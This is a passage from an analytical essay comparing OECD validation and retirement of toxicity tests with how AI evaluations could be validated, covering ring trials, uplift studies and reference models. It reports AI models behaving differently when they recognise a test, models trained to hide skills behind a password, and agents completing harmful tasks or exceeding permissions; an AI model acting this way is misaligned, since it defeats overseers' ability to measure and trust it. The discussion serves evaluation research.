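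By then the narrow wording had also caused a practical problem. The manufacturers of EPISKIN and Skin² had withdrawn both products in 1996 and 1997 for commercial reasons, so laboratories could not buy EPISKIN even though it had passed the validation study.

### Performance standards

ECVAM responded with a catch-up validation of EpiDerm, a rival skin sheet. The OECD uses this term for a shorter study of a method that closely resembles one already validated. EpiDerm's developers adjusted their protocol using 50 chemicals, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the 60 in the original study. Three laboratories then tested a selection of the original 60 as coded samples. With a three-minute exposure, EpiDerm identified 72% of the corrosive chemicals and produced no false positives. Adding a one-hour exposure increased its sensitivity to 88% and lowered its specificity to 86%, a result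 the organisers considered excellent.

Guidance Document 34 turns this shortcut into a general procedure. Once a test has passed full validation, its guideline can include performance standards for similar tests. These standards specify the features a similar test must share with the original, the minimum list of reference chemicals it must be tried on, and the accuracy and reliability it must achieve on them. The standards also prevent one company from controlling a test that the law requires. The OECD will not adopt a guideline that depends on a single patented product, but it can describe the method generically and accept any product that meets the standards.

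The main weakness of performance standards is that the list of reference chemicals is short. The list for Test Guideline 431 had twelve chemicals, six of them corrosive. A skin sheet that missed one corrosive chemical in five would still identify all six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The list is also public, so a developer can adjust a product until it classifies those twelve correctly. ICCVAM asked for more reference chemicals in its 2004 standards for skin corrosion tests. A short list is safer when the new test works the same way as the old one, because the original study then provides much of the evidence.

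The shortcut is harder to justify when the methods differ more. At a workshop in December 2022, officials from OECD countries discussed how to apply performance standards to tests that measure the same biological process with different technology. According to the OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023), the standards had worked well for one-to-one replacements of animal tests and for methods that shared a technique. Participants were open to a broader version but wanted concrete examples first.

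### Combining tests by a fixed rule

No single laboratory test can reproduce everything that happens in an animal. An allergic reaction, for example, involves several steps, and a dish of cells may show only one of them. Toxicologists therefore combine tests. In a defined approach, a fixed rule turns the results of the combined tests into a conclusion. Because the rule leaves no room for judgement, scientists can validate the whole combination as if it were a single test.

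The rule for combining test results matters as much as the choice of tests. For example, three tests might each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and make independent errors.

| Rule for calling a chemical harmful | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone is positive | 80% | 80% |
| At least two of three are positive | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of three is positive | 99% | 51% |

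The majority rule improves both figures. The rule that classes a chemical as harmful if any test is positive catches almost every harmful chemical but wrongly flags about half the harmless ones. Both calculations are optimistic because real tests often fail on the same chemicals, and combining three tests that do so is little better than using one.

In an early trial of combining evidence, researchers in the artificial skin study added acidity measurements and predictions based on chemical structure to the laboratory results for the same 60 chemicals. Together, these identified every corrosive chemical.

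Guidance Document 34 gives little guidance on combinations of tests beyond the principle that a set should be judged mainly on its overall performance. The OECD nevertheless published its first guideline for defined approaches, Guideline 497, in 2021. It covers skin allergy, for which the mouse test was once the new method. NICEATM, the US government centre that supports ICCVAM's work on validation, reports in *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities* that a 2025 update lets laboratories substitute other accepted tests for the original components. The update also added a computer-based approach that estimates the dose at which a chemical starts to cause allergy, which is more useful for setting safe limits than a yes-or-no result.

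Officials at the 2022 workshop disagreed about how to treat the components. A test that detects one step in an allergic reaction may be reliable and still not predict the allergy by itself. Some officials wanted a separate class of guidelines for such tests, and some wanted to relax the review, but opinions differed on which requirements to drop. The OECD would exclude useful tests if it required full predictive accuracy from every component, but without any such requirement, developers could combine tests whose biological meaning nobody had established.

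### A $4 million failure

Validation can also fail after years of work. Harrill (2025), an EPA toxicologist who helps lead the current revision of Guidance Document 34, described one such case to a US advisory committee in *International harmonization of test method validation*. The test used MCF-7 cells, human breast cancer cells that multiply in the presence of oestrogen, to detect chemicals that act like the hormone. Its sponsors nominated it to ICCVAM for validation in 2004. By 2011 ICCVAM had spent more than $4 million and ended the study because laboratories could not reproduce each other's results. Harrill attributes the failure to a "relatively 'minor'" difference in procedure.

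A validation study costs $300,000 to $500,000 on average, according to Harrill, so this one cost at least eight times as much as usual and produced no usable test. But it kept an unreliable test out of regulation. If one laboratory's results had been enough, companies could have received different verdicts on the same chemical depending on which laboratory they used.

Ring trials, in which several laboratories test the same coded samples, are the stage that exposes this kind of fault. Van der Zalm and colleagues reasonably complain that these trials are long, expensive and hard to coordinate, and argue that validation has become more rigid than Guidance Document 34 intended. The guidance suggests that three or four laboratories are often enough, and Harrill reports that some recent studies have used two or three.

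A larger trial can measure the disagreement between laboratories precisely. In 1994, 48 laboratories took part in a ring trial of a test that counts the offspring of water fleas exposed to a chemical. Ten of them repeated the test on dichloroaniline, an industrial chemical, and estimated the concentration that halves the number of offspring. The standard deviation of these estimates was 3.5 micrograms per litre within a laboratory and 6.2 between laboratories. The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations. Two results from one laboratory therefore had to be about 10 micrograms per litre apart to count as different, and two from different laboratories about 17, which the OECD rounds up to 20.

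The trial's organisers had no reference standard and did not calculate sensitivity or specificity. The test measures harm to a water animal directly, so they were mostly concerned with whether different laboratories' results agreed. The test became Test Guideline 211 four years later. The breast cancer cell test did not get far enough in validation for its relevance to matter.

### Readiness criteria and the revised guidance

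The revised guidance is meant to identify weak candidates before anyone pays for a full study. Harrill's expert group has drafted checklists, called readiness criteria, that developers and validation bodies can use at several points in the process. For a laboratory test, they cover:

- **Relevance.** Which regulatory question the test would answer, and the biological reason to expect that it can.
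- **Technical detail.** A full protocol, control samples, the range of substances covered, and how much each critical step can vary before the result changes.
- **Data handling.** How the laboratory records, analyses and stores its results.
- **Repeatability.** Whether the developer's own laboratory gets the same results over time.
- **Transfer.** What happened when at least one other laboratory tried the protocol, including any changes it needed.
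- **Independent audit.** Whether an outsider has checked the data.

Validating a computer model requires different evidence, such as its training data, its software version and an analysis of its wrong predictions. Harrill does not think a method needs a numerical score, and evaluators would not expect a complete checklist at the start.

The question most likely to have helped with the breast cancer cell test is how much a step can vary. A developer who deliberately changed small details of the procedure might have found the fault in one laboratory for far less than $4 million. But the 2005 guidance already recommended prevalidation and transfer to a second laboratory, so a missing instruction does not fully explain the failure. The new checklists will help only if sponsors are willing to stop when the answers are bad, which is hard after several years of work.

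Checklists also don't provide funding for the studies that follow. In January 2023, the OECD's national coordinators called for the "urgent mobilisation" of resources to show that methods developed in one laboratory work in others. Harrill lists further causes of delay that checklists can't remove, including the loss of key staff and the difficulty of shipping chemicals across borders.

The revision of Guidance Document 34 began in 2023 and should finish in 2027, according to ESTIV, the European society for laboratory-based toxicology. Besides the readiness criteria, the revised document will cover the development of defined approaches and training before a method moves to a new laboratory. NICEATM expects the draft to go to OECD countries for approval in the 2027 review cycle. US officials are leading the chapters on readiness, study design and the essential elements of validation.

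On June 15, 2026, while this work was going on, the US National Institutes of Health announced a new Office of Research Innovation, Validation, and Application, with NICEATM as one of its two divisions (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Formally Launches Office of Research Innovation, Validation, and Application*). The NIH (2026) says the office will develop, validate and expand the use of animal-free methods. This may help with the shortage of money and coordination, but it also puts the centre that evaluates new methods inside an office whose purpose is to promote them. Guidance Document 34 advises that people who oversee a validation study should have no stake in its outcome.

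## How an AI evaluation could be validated

Each step in validating a toxicity test has a partial counterpart in AI evaluation, but no published AI evaluation appears to have gone through all of them.

### The nearest thing to a ring trial

In October and November 2024, government AI institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on the same benchmarks and compared results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives all three institutes' scores on two benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes some questions the text doesn't answer. The institutes knew that both benchmarks were probably saturated, but they wanted to learn about joint testing, not about the model.

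| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the difference to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the software that extracted the final answer from its text. Correcting these removed nearly all of the gap.

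The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The American testers told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, and their score was 9.4 points above the UK's. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points. By the calculation that toxicologists used for the water flea test, two institutes' results would have to differ by about 13 points (4.7 × √2 × 1.96) before anyone could conclude that they had tested models of different ability. If the ± figures are standard errors, as their size suggests, a difference of about 1 point would be enough to conclude this within a single institute.

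Three institutes are too few to estimate the spread in scores precisely, and a stricter protocol would have narrowed it. But the published margins of error covered less than a tenth of the disagreement that could arise when institutes chose their own prompts. If the legal threshold had been 80, the same model would have scored above it in Washington and below it in London.

Toxicologists would call this exercise prevalidation, because the participants knew which model they had and fixed discrepancies together as they went. In a ring trial, an organiser would give each institute several models under code names, perhaps including the same model twice, and the institutes would not confer until they had submitted their results. The code names would not fully hide the models' identities, since a model may give its own name or have a recognisable style.

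AI testers have an advantage over chemists because they can all run identical software. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), proposed that evaluations be portable, meaning that other institutions can easily run them on their own equipment. Portability makes a ring trial cheaper, but it can also make agreement meaningless, because institutes that all run the same faulty code will get the same wrong answer. At least some participants should therefore rebuild the test from its written procedure.

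### Runs, settings and graders

A later exercise by the same network had such faults. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Nine government bodies took part. In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly released models 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. One challenge told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On the easier benchmark, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around these problems, but the testers' mistakes were partly responsible for the low scores.

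The institutes also changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse when testers raised the temperature, which makes output more random. These findings may not hold for stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens.

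On 45 of the 79 easier challenges, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt at each would have been unreliable. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The other strand tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people graded it independently. One AI grader's verdict differed from the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's differed in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. AI and human verdicts had matched more often in the network's previous exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which covered conversation instead of agents.

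Seah and colleagues treat the human verdicts as the reference standard, but people could not always agree on whether a task was malicious, or whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some of what counts as grader error is therefore disagreement about the rules, which could be reduced by clarifying the rules but not by improving the grader.

These exercises are less like ring trials than their long lists of participating countries can suggest. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the roles of all ten member institutes in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the exercise on agents, Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks, translated and graded others, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, but there is no record of it running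 a model. Its work is valuable, particularly for a test's relevance in Kiswahili, but it cannot show whether Kenya would have obtained the same scores as Singapore, which is what a ring trial measures.

### Trials with people as a reference standard

Relevance is fairly easy to argue for some evaluations. A model that breaks into a realistic network has done something close to the harm itself. Relevance is harder to argue for biological risk, because a model mostly gives advice that a person has to act on in a laboratory. A benchmark of biology questions measures the quality of the advice but not what people can do with it, which is what the regulator wants to know.

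A human uplift study can measure that. In the most rigorous kind, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, 77 could use the internet and the leading models, and the other 76 could use only the internet. All of them worked on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know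 who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI access cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. People with AI access did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

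The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates, *p* and *q*, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

for a conventional 5% test with an 80% chance of success. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is about 320, or four times as many people as the trial had.

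These results look very different from benchmark scores for the same generation of models. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by giving the same questions to models alone, novices with models and novices with only the internet. The study used eight sets of written and computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants came from outside the sciences and 47 from scientific or technical fields. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than novices with models, which means that people used the models too badly to get their full benefit.

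The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's. The two ratios measure different things, accuracy on questions and success at laboratory work, and the participants differed too. Even so, a regulator in 2025 who assumed that a fourfold improvement in accuracy on questions meant a fourfold improvement in the laboratory would probably have been wrong.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) draws another explanation from the participants' conversations with the models, which often gave incorrect advice. Models' advice on lab work has become more accurate since mid-2025, so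 if incorrect advice was the main obstacle, the trial's reassuring result will not apply to current models.

Validating a benchmark against trials would take more than one trial. A benchmark scores each model separately, but participants in the trial could switch between several companies' models, so it produced a single result for a generation of models. To find out whether models with higher scores help people more, researchers would need separate trials of weak, middling and strong models, with enough participants in each trial to give a clear answer. They would also have to allow for error in the trials themselves, as toxicologists do with the rabbit test.

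A shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to such trials than cost, according to a post by one of the trial's organisers for the evaluation group METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for creating two leading biology benchmarks, and took four people more than a year of full-time work. Trials of whether models help teams of experts, who are probably the more dangerous users, would be harder to run.

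Millions of people already ask models about their health, so researchers could check both medical benchmarks and trials against evidence from actual use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that benchmarks are necessary in medicine but cannot predict performance with real patients, partly because no benchmark can show whether its own proxy for a health outcome is a good one. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing tests before release with monitoring afterwards and correcting the tests where the two disagree. Evaluations of biological attack risk cannot be validated this way, because there are too few attacks to compare with a benchmark and nobody can ethically create more.

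### Models of known ability

The simplest AI equivalent of a list of reference chemicals is a set of older models. An evaluation of hacking ability should give low scores to models that have failed at realistic attacks and high scores to those that have succeeded. For example, a cheaper test meant to predict success on the UK's Zero Energy network should at least score GPT-6 Astra higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into the network.

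Testers must establish a reference model's ability with evidence other than the kind of test being validated. If the only evidence that a model is good at biology is its score on biology benchmarks, a new benchmark may agree with the old ones only because it shares their faults. The panel of reference models must also remain available. An AI company can retire a model that only it can run, just as EPISKIN's manufacturer withdrew its product. Testers can keep open-weight models indefinitely, but the best of these are some months behind the frontier, so a panel made up only of them would have no models at the highest level of ability.

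Researchers could also create reference models. They might take two copies of a model, train one in a skill that the other lacks, and see whether the evaluation tells them apart. They could also remove a skill from a model, or train the model to hide it unless the prompt contains a password, and see whether testers can elicit it. Because the researchers would know what they had changed, they could calculate the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity, as they would for a medical test. For dangerous skills they should use harmless substitutes, such as an obscure programming language, since a model trained to make weapons would itself be dangerous. However, a model trained to hide a skill may be easier to expose than one that learned to hide it on its own.

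Even a perfect record on such a panel is limited evidence. A test that misclassified one model in four would still classify ten out of ten correctly about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). Models from the same company share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of models from different companies.

The applicability domain is a bigger difficulty. A chemist can often tell from a new substance's structure whether it resembles those on which a test has worked. But regulators are most interested in models that are more capable than any before them, which are by definition outside the reference panel's range. Suppose every model on the panel failed a hacking test because it lost track of long tasks. The test would appear to measure hacking ability accurately but would actually measure persistence. A new model that could stay on track would score much higher,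 even if it were no better at hacking. The original Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower was misleading for a similar reason.

Evaluators could at least state the range of model ability over which a test has worked. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, and the estimates change very little when a different benchmark is used as the fixed point. A validation report could use this scale to give the upper limit of the range. A result from a model above that limit would still be evidence, but it would need support from another method. Because the scale comes from benchmark scores, it can show that a model is unusually capable but not that a benchmark is relevant to harm.

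### What evaluators should disclose

None of this is possible if evaluators don't report what they did. The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, though they say that it would be fairly easy to extend. It asks for:

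- the threat that the test relates to, and which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability
- the number and type of questions, an example, and how the evaluators created and checked the scoring rules
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the methods of elicitation
- typical and best scores, the number of runs and the margin of error
- how people performed on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense
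- what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them

Some of these details could help an attacker, so STREAM proposes showing them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing that body's statement instead.

Even a small change to a well-known test can make its name misleading if the change isn't disclosed. OpenAI once converted a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended answers, which made it harder and more realistic but meant the scores were no longer comparable with anyone else's. OpenAI reported the change, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot follow such changes unless companies document them well.

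Government guidance covers similar topics. NIST has published advice on evaluation practice, NIST AI 800-2. The network of institutes designed its first best-practice document, completed in 2026, to complement NIST's and add recommendations for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's document covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation, and keep logs that help find errors. The disagreements in the 2024 pilot came from differences in these areas.

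Full disclosure doesn't make a test valid. STREAM assesses the quality of the report, not the evaluation itself, so a company could score well with an irrelevant benchmark, but it would have to explain publicly how the benchmark relates to the threat. That explanation would be useful because most evaluations have measured models in isolation. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the systems. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a newer review of how far biosecurity tests are from estimating actual risk.

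### Whether validation can keep up

One objection to validating evaluations this way is that it takes too long. The artificial skin test took about ten years to validate. Companies released four new frontier models during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the results came out six months after the trial ended. The UK's institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and the test might have stopped being useful before another year of validation was complete.

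One reply is to validate the procedure for building tasks and then replace the tasks themselves as often as necessary. The OECD's performance standards rest on a similar idea. For an AI evaluation it might work as follows:

1. An institute writes down how to build the test, including who writes the tasks, how difficult they should be, how someone checks that each can be solved, and how to score them.
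2. Two teams build separate sets of tasks from these instructions without consulting each other.
3. Both sets go to the same panel of reference models, which should get similar scores on each.
4. Researchers compare one set with an expensive reference standard, such as a trial with people.
5. Each later set needs only the check against the reference models before it comes into use.

The third step requires many tasks. If a model's true success rate is 80% and each set has 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 4 percentage points. The scores could differ by almost 8 points by chance, so a real 5-point difference in difficulty would usually go unnoticed.

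The approach suits question sets better than large simulations. A team can write another 200 questions in weeks, but it cannot build two networks like Zero Energy every few months. Developers can also train for the described type of task, as they appear to do with secret benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than real ability. Once the tasks become too easy, the evaluation will need harder ones. These would require repeating the fourth step, because a trial that linked easy tasks to real laboratory work provides no evidence about difficult ones.

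METR's post instead proposes that companies keep using quick benchmarks for each release, while researchers run trials about twice a year to check whether the results still mean what people think they mean. Some models would therefore come out before anyone knew whether their tests were valid. For this reason, the post limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that only it can run, for example, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands of computers.

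Both replies seem adequate for much of the problem. Validation was always going to cover more than one model, and a well-understood test that is a year old may be more useful than a new one that nobody has checked. But both replies depend on the procedure staying valid for several generations of models, and there is little evidence so far on how long procedures stay valid.

### When a model recognises the test

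Faster validation does not help with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of their runs. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error from 0.3 to 0.03 percentage points, which makes testers more confident in an estimate that is still a tenth of the true rate.

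If the testers knew how often the model recognised the test, they could correct for it by dividing the measured 1% by the share of runs in which the model didn't recognise it. But the model's written reasoning reveals only some of the cases. If the model recognised the test in nine out of ten runs and the testers detected this in only five, their corrected estimate would be 2%, a fifth of the true rate of 10%.

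A test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seah and colleagues found a few agents that carried out a harmful task while remarking that it was a simulation. One produced a false identity for a government application and added a warning to use such exercises responsibly. An agent like that might have refused if it had believed the situation was real. Because the error can go in either direction, a regulator cannot deal with it just by adding a safety margin in one direction.

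Several checks could reduce the uncertainty, though none removes it:

- **More realistic tests.** Seah and colleagues recommend tools that copy the conventions of real services, since agents noticed when a simulated one behaved oddly. More capable models will probably notice subtler signs.
- **Matched pairs.** Testers can give a model the same choice in an obvious test and in a realistic one. If its conduct changes, the test result is a poor guide to real use. If it doesn't, the model may have recognised both.
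- **Changes inside the model.** Researchers with access to the weights can look for internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test, suppress it and run the test again. They then have to show that they suppressed the right thing and did not simply damage the model.
- **Records of real use.** A developer can compare what a model did in tests with what it does for customers, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest for evaluations in general.

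A model's behavior in real use is the most direct evidence of whether an evaluation is valid, because that behavior is what the evaluation was meant to predict. This evidence is useful for failures that are common enough to count, such as an agent exceeding its permissions in office work. It comes too late to inform the decision to release that model, but it can show whether the same evaluation should be given any weight for the next one.

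## Updating and retiring tests

The OECD adopted its first 51 Test Guidelines in May 1981 and had more than 160 by December 2024, according to an OECD brochure. Its list of adoptions records only eleven deletions up to July 2023 (OECD, 2023). Keeping a toxicity test that is no longer needed does little harm if its results are still sound. But an AI evaluation that has stopped working can clear dangerous models for as long as the law accepts it, so AI regulators will need to retire tests much more often than toxicologists do.

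### How the OECD changes its collection

Each country in the system appoints a national coordinator, a government representative who gathers the views of the country's experts. The coordinators meet once a year, usually in April. Companies, scientific societies and animal welfare groups can all suggest a new test, a revision or a deletion, but a coordinator, the European Commission or the OECD's staff must submit the proposal. The deadline is 15 November, according to slides by Delrue (2025), who works in the OECD's chemical safety division. If the coordinators accept a project, experts develop the text, governments comment on it, usually in two rounds, and the coordinators approve it by consensus. A committee then adopts it. These steps typically take one and a half to three years, not counting most of the validation work.

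Under the programme's procedural guide, OECD (2009), governments usually have 6 to 12 weeks to comment, and silence counts as agreement. The OECD shortened the process in 2018, when its governing Council began delegating the adoption of guidelines to a committee instead of adopting every batch itself.

Most changes to OECD test guidelines are small. In July 2023 the OECD published two new guidelines, updated five and corrected fourteen. In June 2025 it announced 56 updates, according to *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025), written for ICAPO, which represents animal protection groups at the OECD. One change removed the EpiSkin skin sheet from two guidelines because laboratories could no longer buy it, as had happened once before, in the 1990s. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) lists several new guidelines,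 including one for ToxTracker, a cell-based test for genetic damage that had been on the OECD's work plan since 2017.

The OECD reviews its guidelines periodically, but each one stays in force until somebody proposes a change and the coordinators agree. Guideline 406, which tests for skin allergy on guinea pigs, went almost thirty years without an update. *Exciting Updates to the OECD Test Guidelines Program* (Haugabrooks and Ponder, 2021) reports that the new version tells laboratories to use guinea pigs only as a last resort. By then the OECD had been accepting a mouse test for the same hazard for 19 years and non-animal tests for six.

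When the OECD updates or deletes a guideline, the old version remains valid for another 18 months. The OECD set this transition period in November 2012 to give governments time to amend laws that cite a particular version. After it ends, laboratories should not use the old version for new studies. If they do, they lose the guarantee of Mutual Acceptance of Data, the OECD rule that obliges member countries to accept each other's safety studies. The OECD keeps the old texts available so that officials can interpret studies done when those texts were current.

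### Retiring the lethal-dose test

The OECD's best-documented deletion of a test guideline is that of Guideline 401, the classical lethal-dose test. Laboratories gave groups of animals different doses of a substance and estimated the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. The OECD adopted the guideline in May 1981 and cut the number of animals per test from 30 to 20 in February 1987.

OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) calls the original test scientifically sound but admits that it was designed without truly considering how to avoid unnecessary animal suffering. Public pressure grew during the 1980s, and the UK, Germany and the US led the development of three replacements. OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001) gives the numbers of animals the final versions were expected to use.

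| Guideline | First adopted | Procedure | Animals per test | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420, fixed dose | 1992 | Single animals, then groups of five, receive set doses; testers look for clear signs of poisoning, not death | 5 to 7 | 1 | A range for the LD50 |
| 423, acute toxic class | 1996 | Groups of three receive set doses; the number of deaths determines the next dose | 7 on average | 2 to 3 | A range for the LD50 |
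| 425, up-and-down | 1998 | One animal at a time; the dose rises after a survival and falls after a death | 6 to 9 | 2 to 3 | An estimate of the LD50 with a confidence interval |

The up-and-down test uses fewer animals by concentrating on the doses that give the most information. Suppose the first animal survives a dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram. The next receives about three times as much, 320 milligrams, and dies, so the third receives 100 again. Most animals therefore get doses near the LD50, and few die from a dose that was obviously lethal.

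A different kind of evidence supported each replacement. Several studies had found that the fixed-dose test usually put substances in the same hazard class as the old test did. Nine laboratories in five countries tried the acute toxic class test on 20 substances, and it ranked them at least as well as the old test while using 70% fewer animals on average. US scientists ran thousands of computer simulations of the up-and-down test. According to EPA's *Up-and-Down Procedure Methodology*, an independent panel concluded in July 2000 that the revised test estimated the LD50 better than Guideline 401 did, and with fewer animals. The panel added that the revised test took longer, cost more and was more complicated.

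All three replacements perform poorly on substances whose death rate rises only slowly with the dose. The fixed-dose test may put such a substance in too strict a class, but almost never in one that is too lenient. Even while the OECD was deleting the old test, Guideline 401, its guidance measured these errors against the LD50 that the old test would give, which it treated as the "true" value.

### Why the deletion took ten years

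The first replacement was available in July 1992, but the old test's deletion did not take effect until December 17, 2002. This was mainly because regulators used the old test's results for many purposes, and the early replacements did not suit all of them.

The EPA, for example, required child-resistant packaging for household pesticides with an LD50 of 1,500 milligrams per kilogram or less. A test that places a pesticide's LD50 between 300 and 2,000 cannot show whether it needs the packaging. EPA toxicologists also wanted a confidence interval, because they would recommend the packaging if there was even a 5% chance that the LD50 was 1,500 or lower. Some regulators needed data on doses of up to 5,000 milligrams, and others used the LD50 of each ingredient to calculate the toxicity of a mixture.

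The OECD sent its members a questionnaire about these uses and held expert meetings in Rome in 1998 and Arlington in 1999. In June 1999 its chemicals committees concluded that the replacements could not meet every need, but neither could Guideline 401. They agreed in principle to delete Guideline 401 once experts had revised all three replacements. In February 2000 they postponed the deadlines, citing unexpected questions about mixtures and possible legal problems. The experts reached full agreement in August 2000, but comments from nine governments and industry, some statistical corrections and two more rounds of committee approval took another 16 months. The Council adopted the decision on December 17, 2001.

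The Council allowed one year for laboratories and governments to get used to the new tests. (The adoption list dates the deletion to the Council's decision, while OECD's *Test No. 401* gives the date the deletion took effect, a year later.) Regulators would still accept a study that used the old test if the laboratory could show that the study had begun before the deadline. A company that began one later might have to repeat it with a new test. Even after the deletion, the American statute on household products kept its own rat test.

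Part of the delay had a practical reason. If the OECD had deleted Guideline 401 in 1992, the EPA would have had no agreed test that produced the number its packaging rule required. Before an AI regulator retires a test, it should likewise find out which thresholds, licences and contracts refer to the result. Limiting those references from the start would be even easier.

### Reviewing a whole set at once

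The OECD has also retired tests after reviewing all its guidelines on one subject. In 2011 it added a review of its genetic toxicity guidelines to its work plan (OECD, 2017). It deleted six of them, all little used, on April 2, 2014, along with an unrelated test on fish. One of the six, OECD's *Test No. 479*, detected exchanges of material between the two copies of a chromosome. The deletions came exactly 18 months after the Council adopted a batch of guidelines in October 2012, so these seven were probably among the first to follow the new transition period.

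Officials who review old tests one at a time can usually find a reason to keep each one. Reviewing the whole set together makes it easier to notice that another test does the same job better, or that the old one is no longer needed. In 2017 the OECD deleted Guideline 415, a reproductive study dating from 1983, because laboratories no longer used it and better alternatives existed, according to a copy of its announcement on Chemycal. National advisers can then follow the OECD's decisions. In *Stage 1 in vitro genotoxicity testing*, for example, the UK's Committee on Mutagenicity does not recommend cell-based tests whose guidelines the OECD has deleted.

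The drawback is that a mistake can spread through the whole set. As part of the review, the OECD added or rewrote nine genetic toxicity guidelines in 2014 and 2015, and had to correct all nine in July 2016. In the revised guidelines, the OECD also told laboratories to give equal weight to three criteria when deciding whether a result was positive. Delrue reports that this caused problems, particularly with the criterion that compares a study with the laboratory's past results. In 2025 the OECD reduced that criterion's weight in two guidelines, with at least two more to follow.

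### What should trigger a review of an AI evaluation

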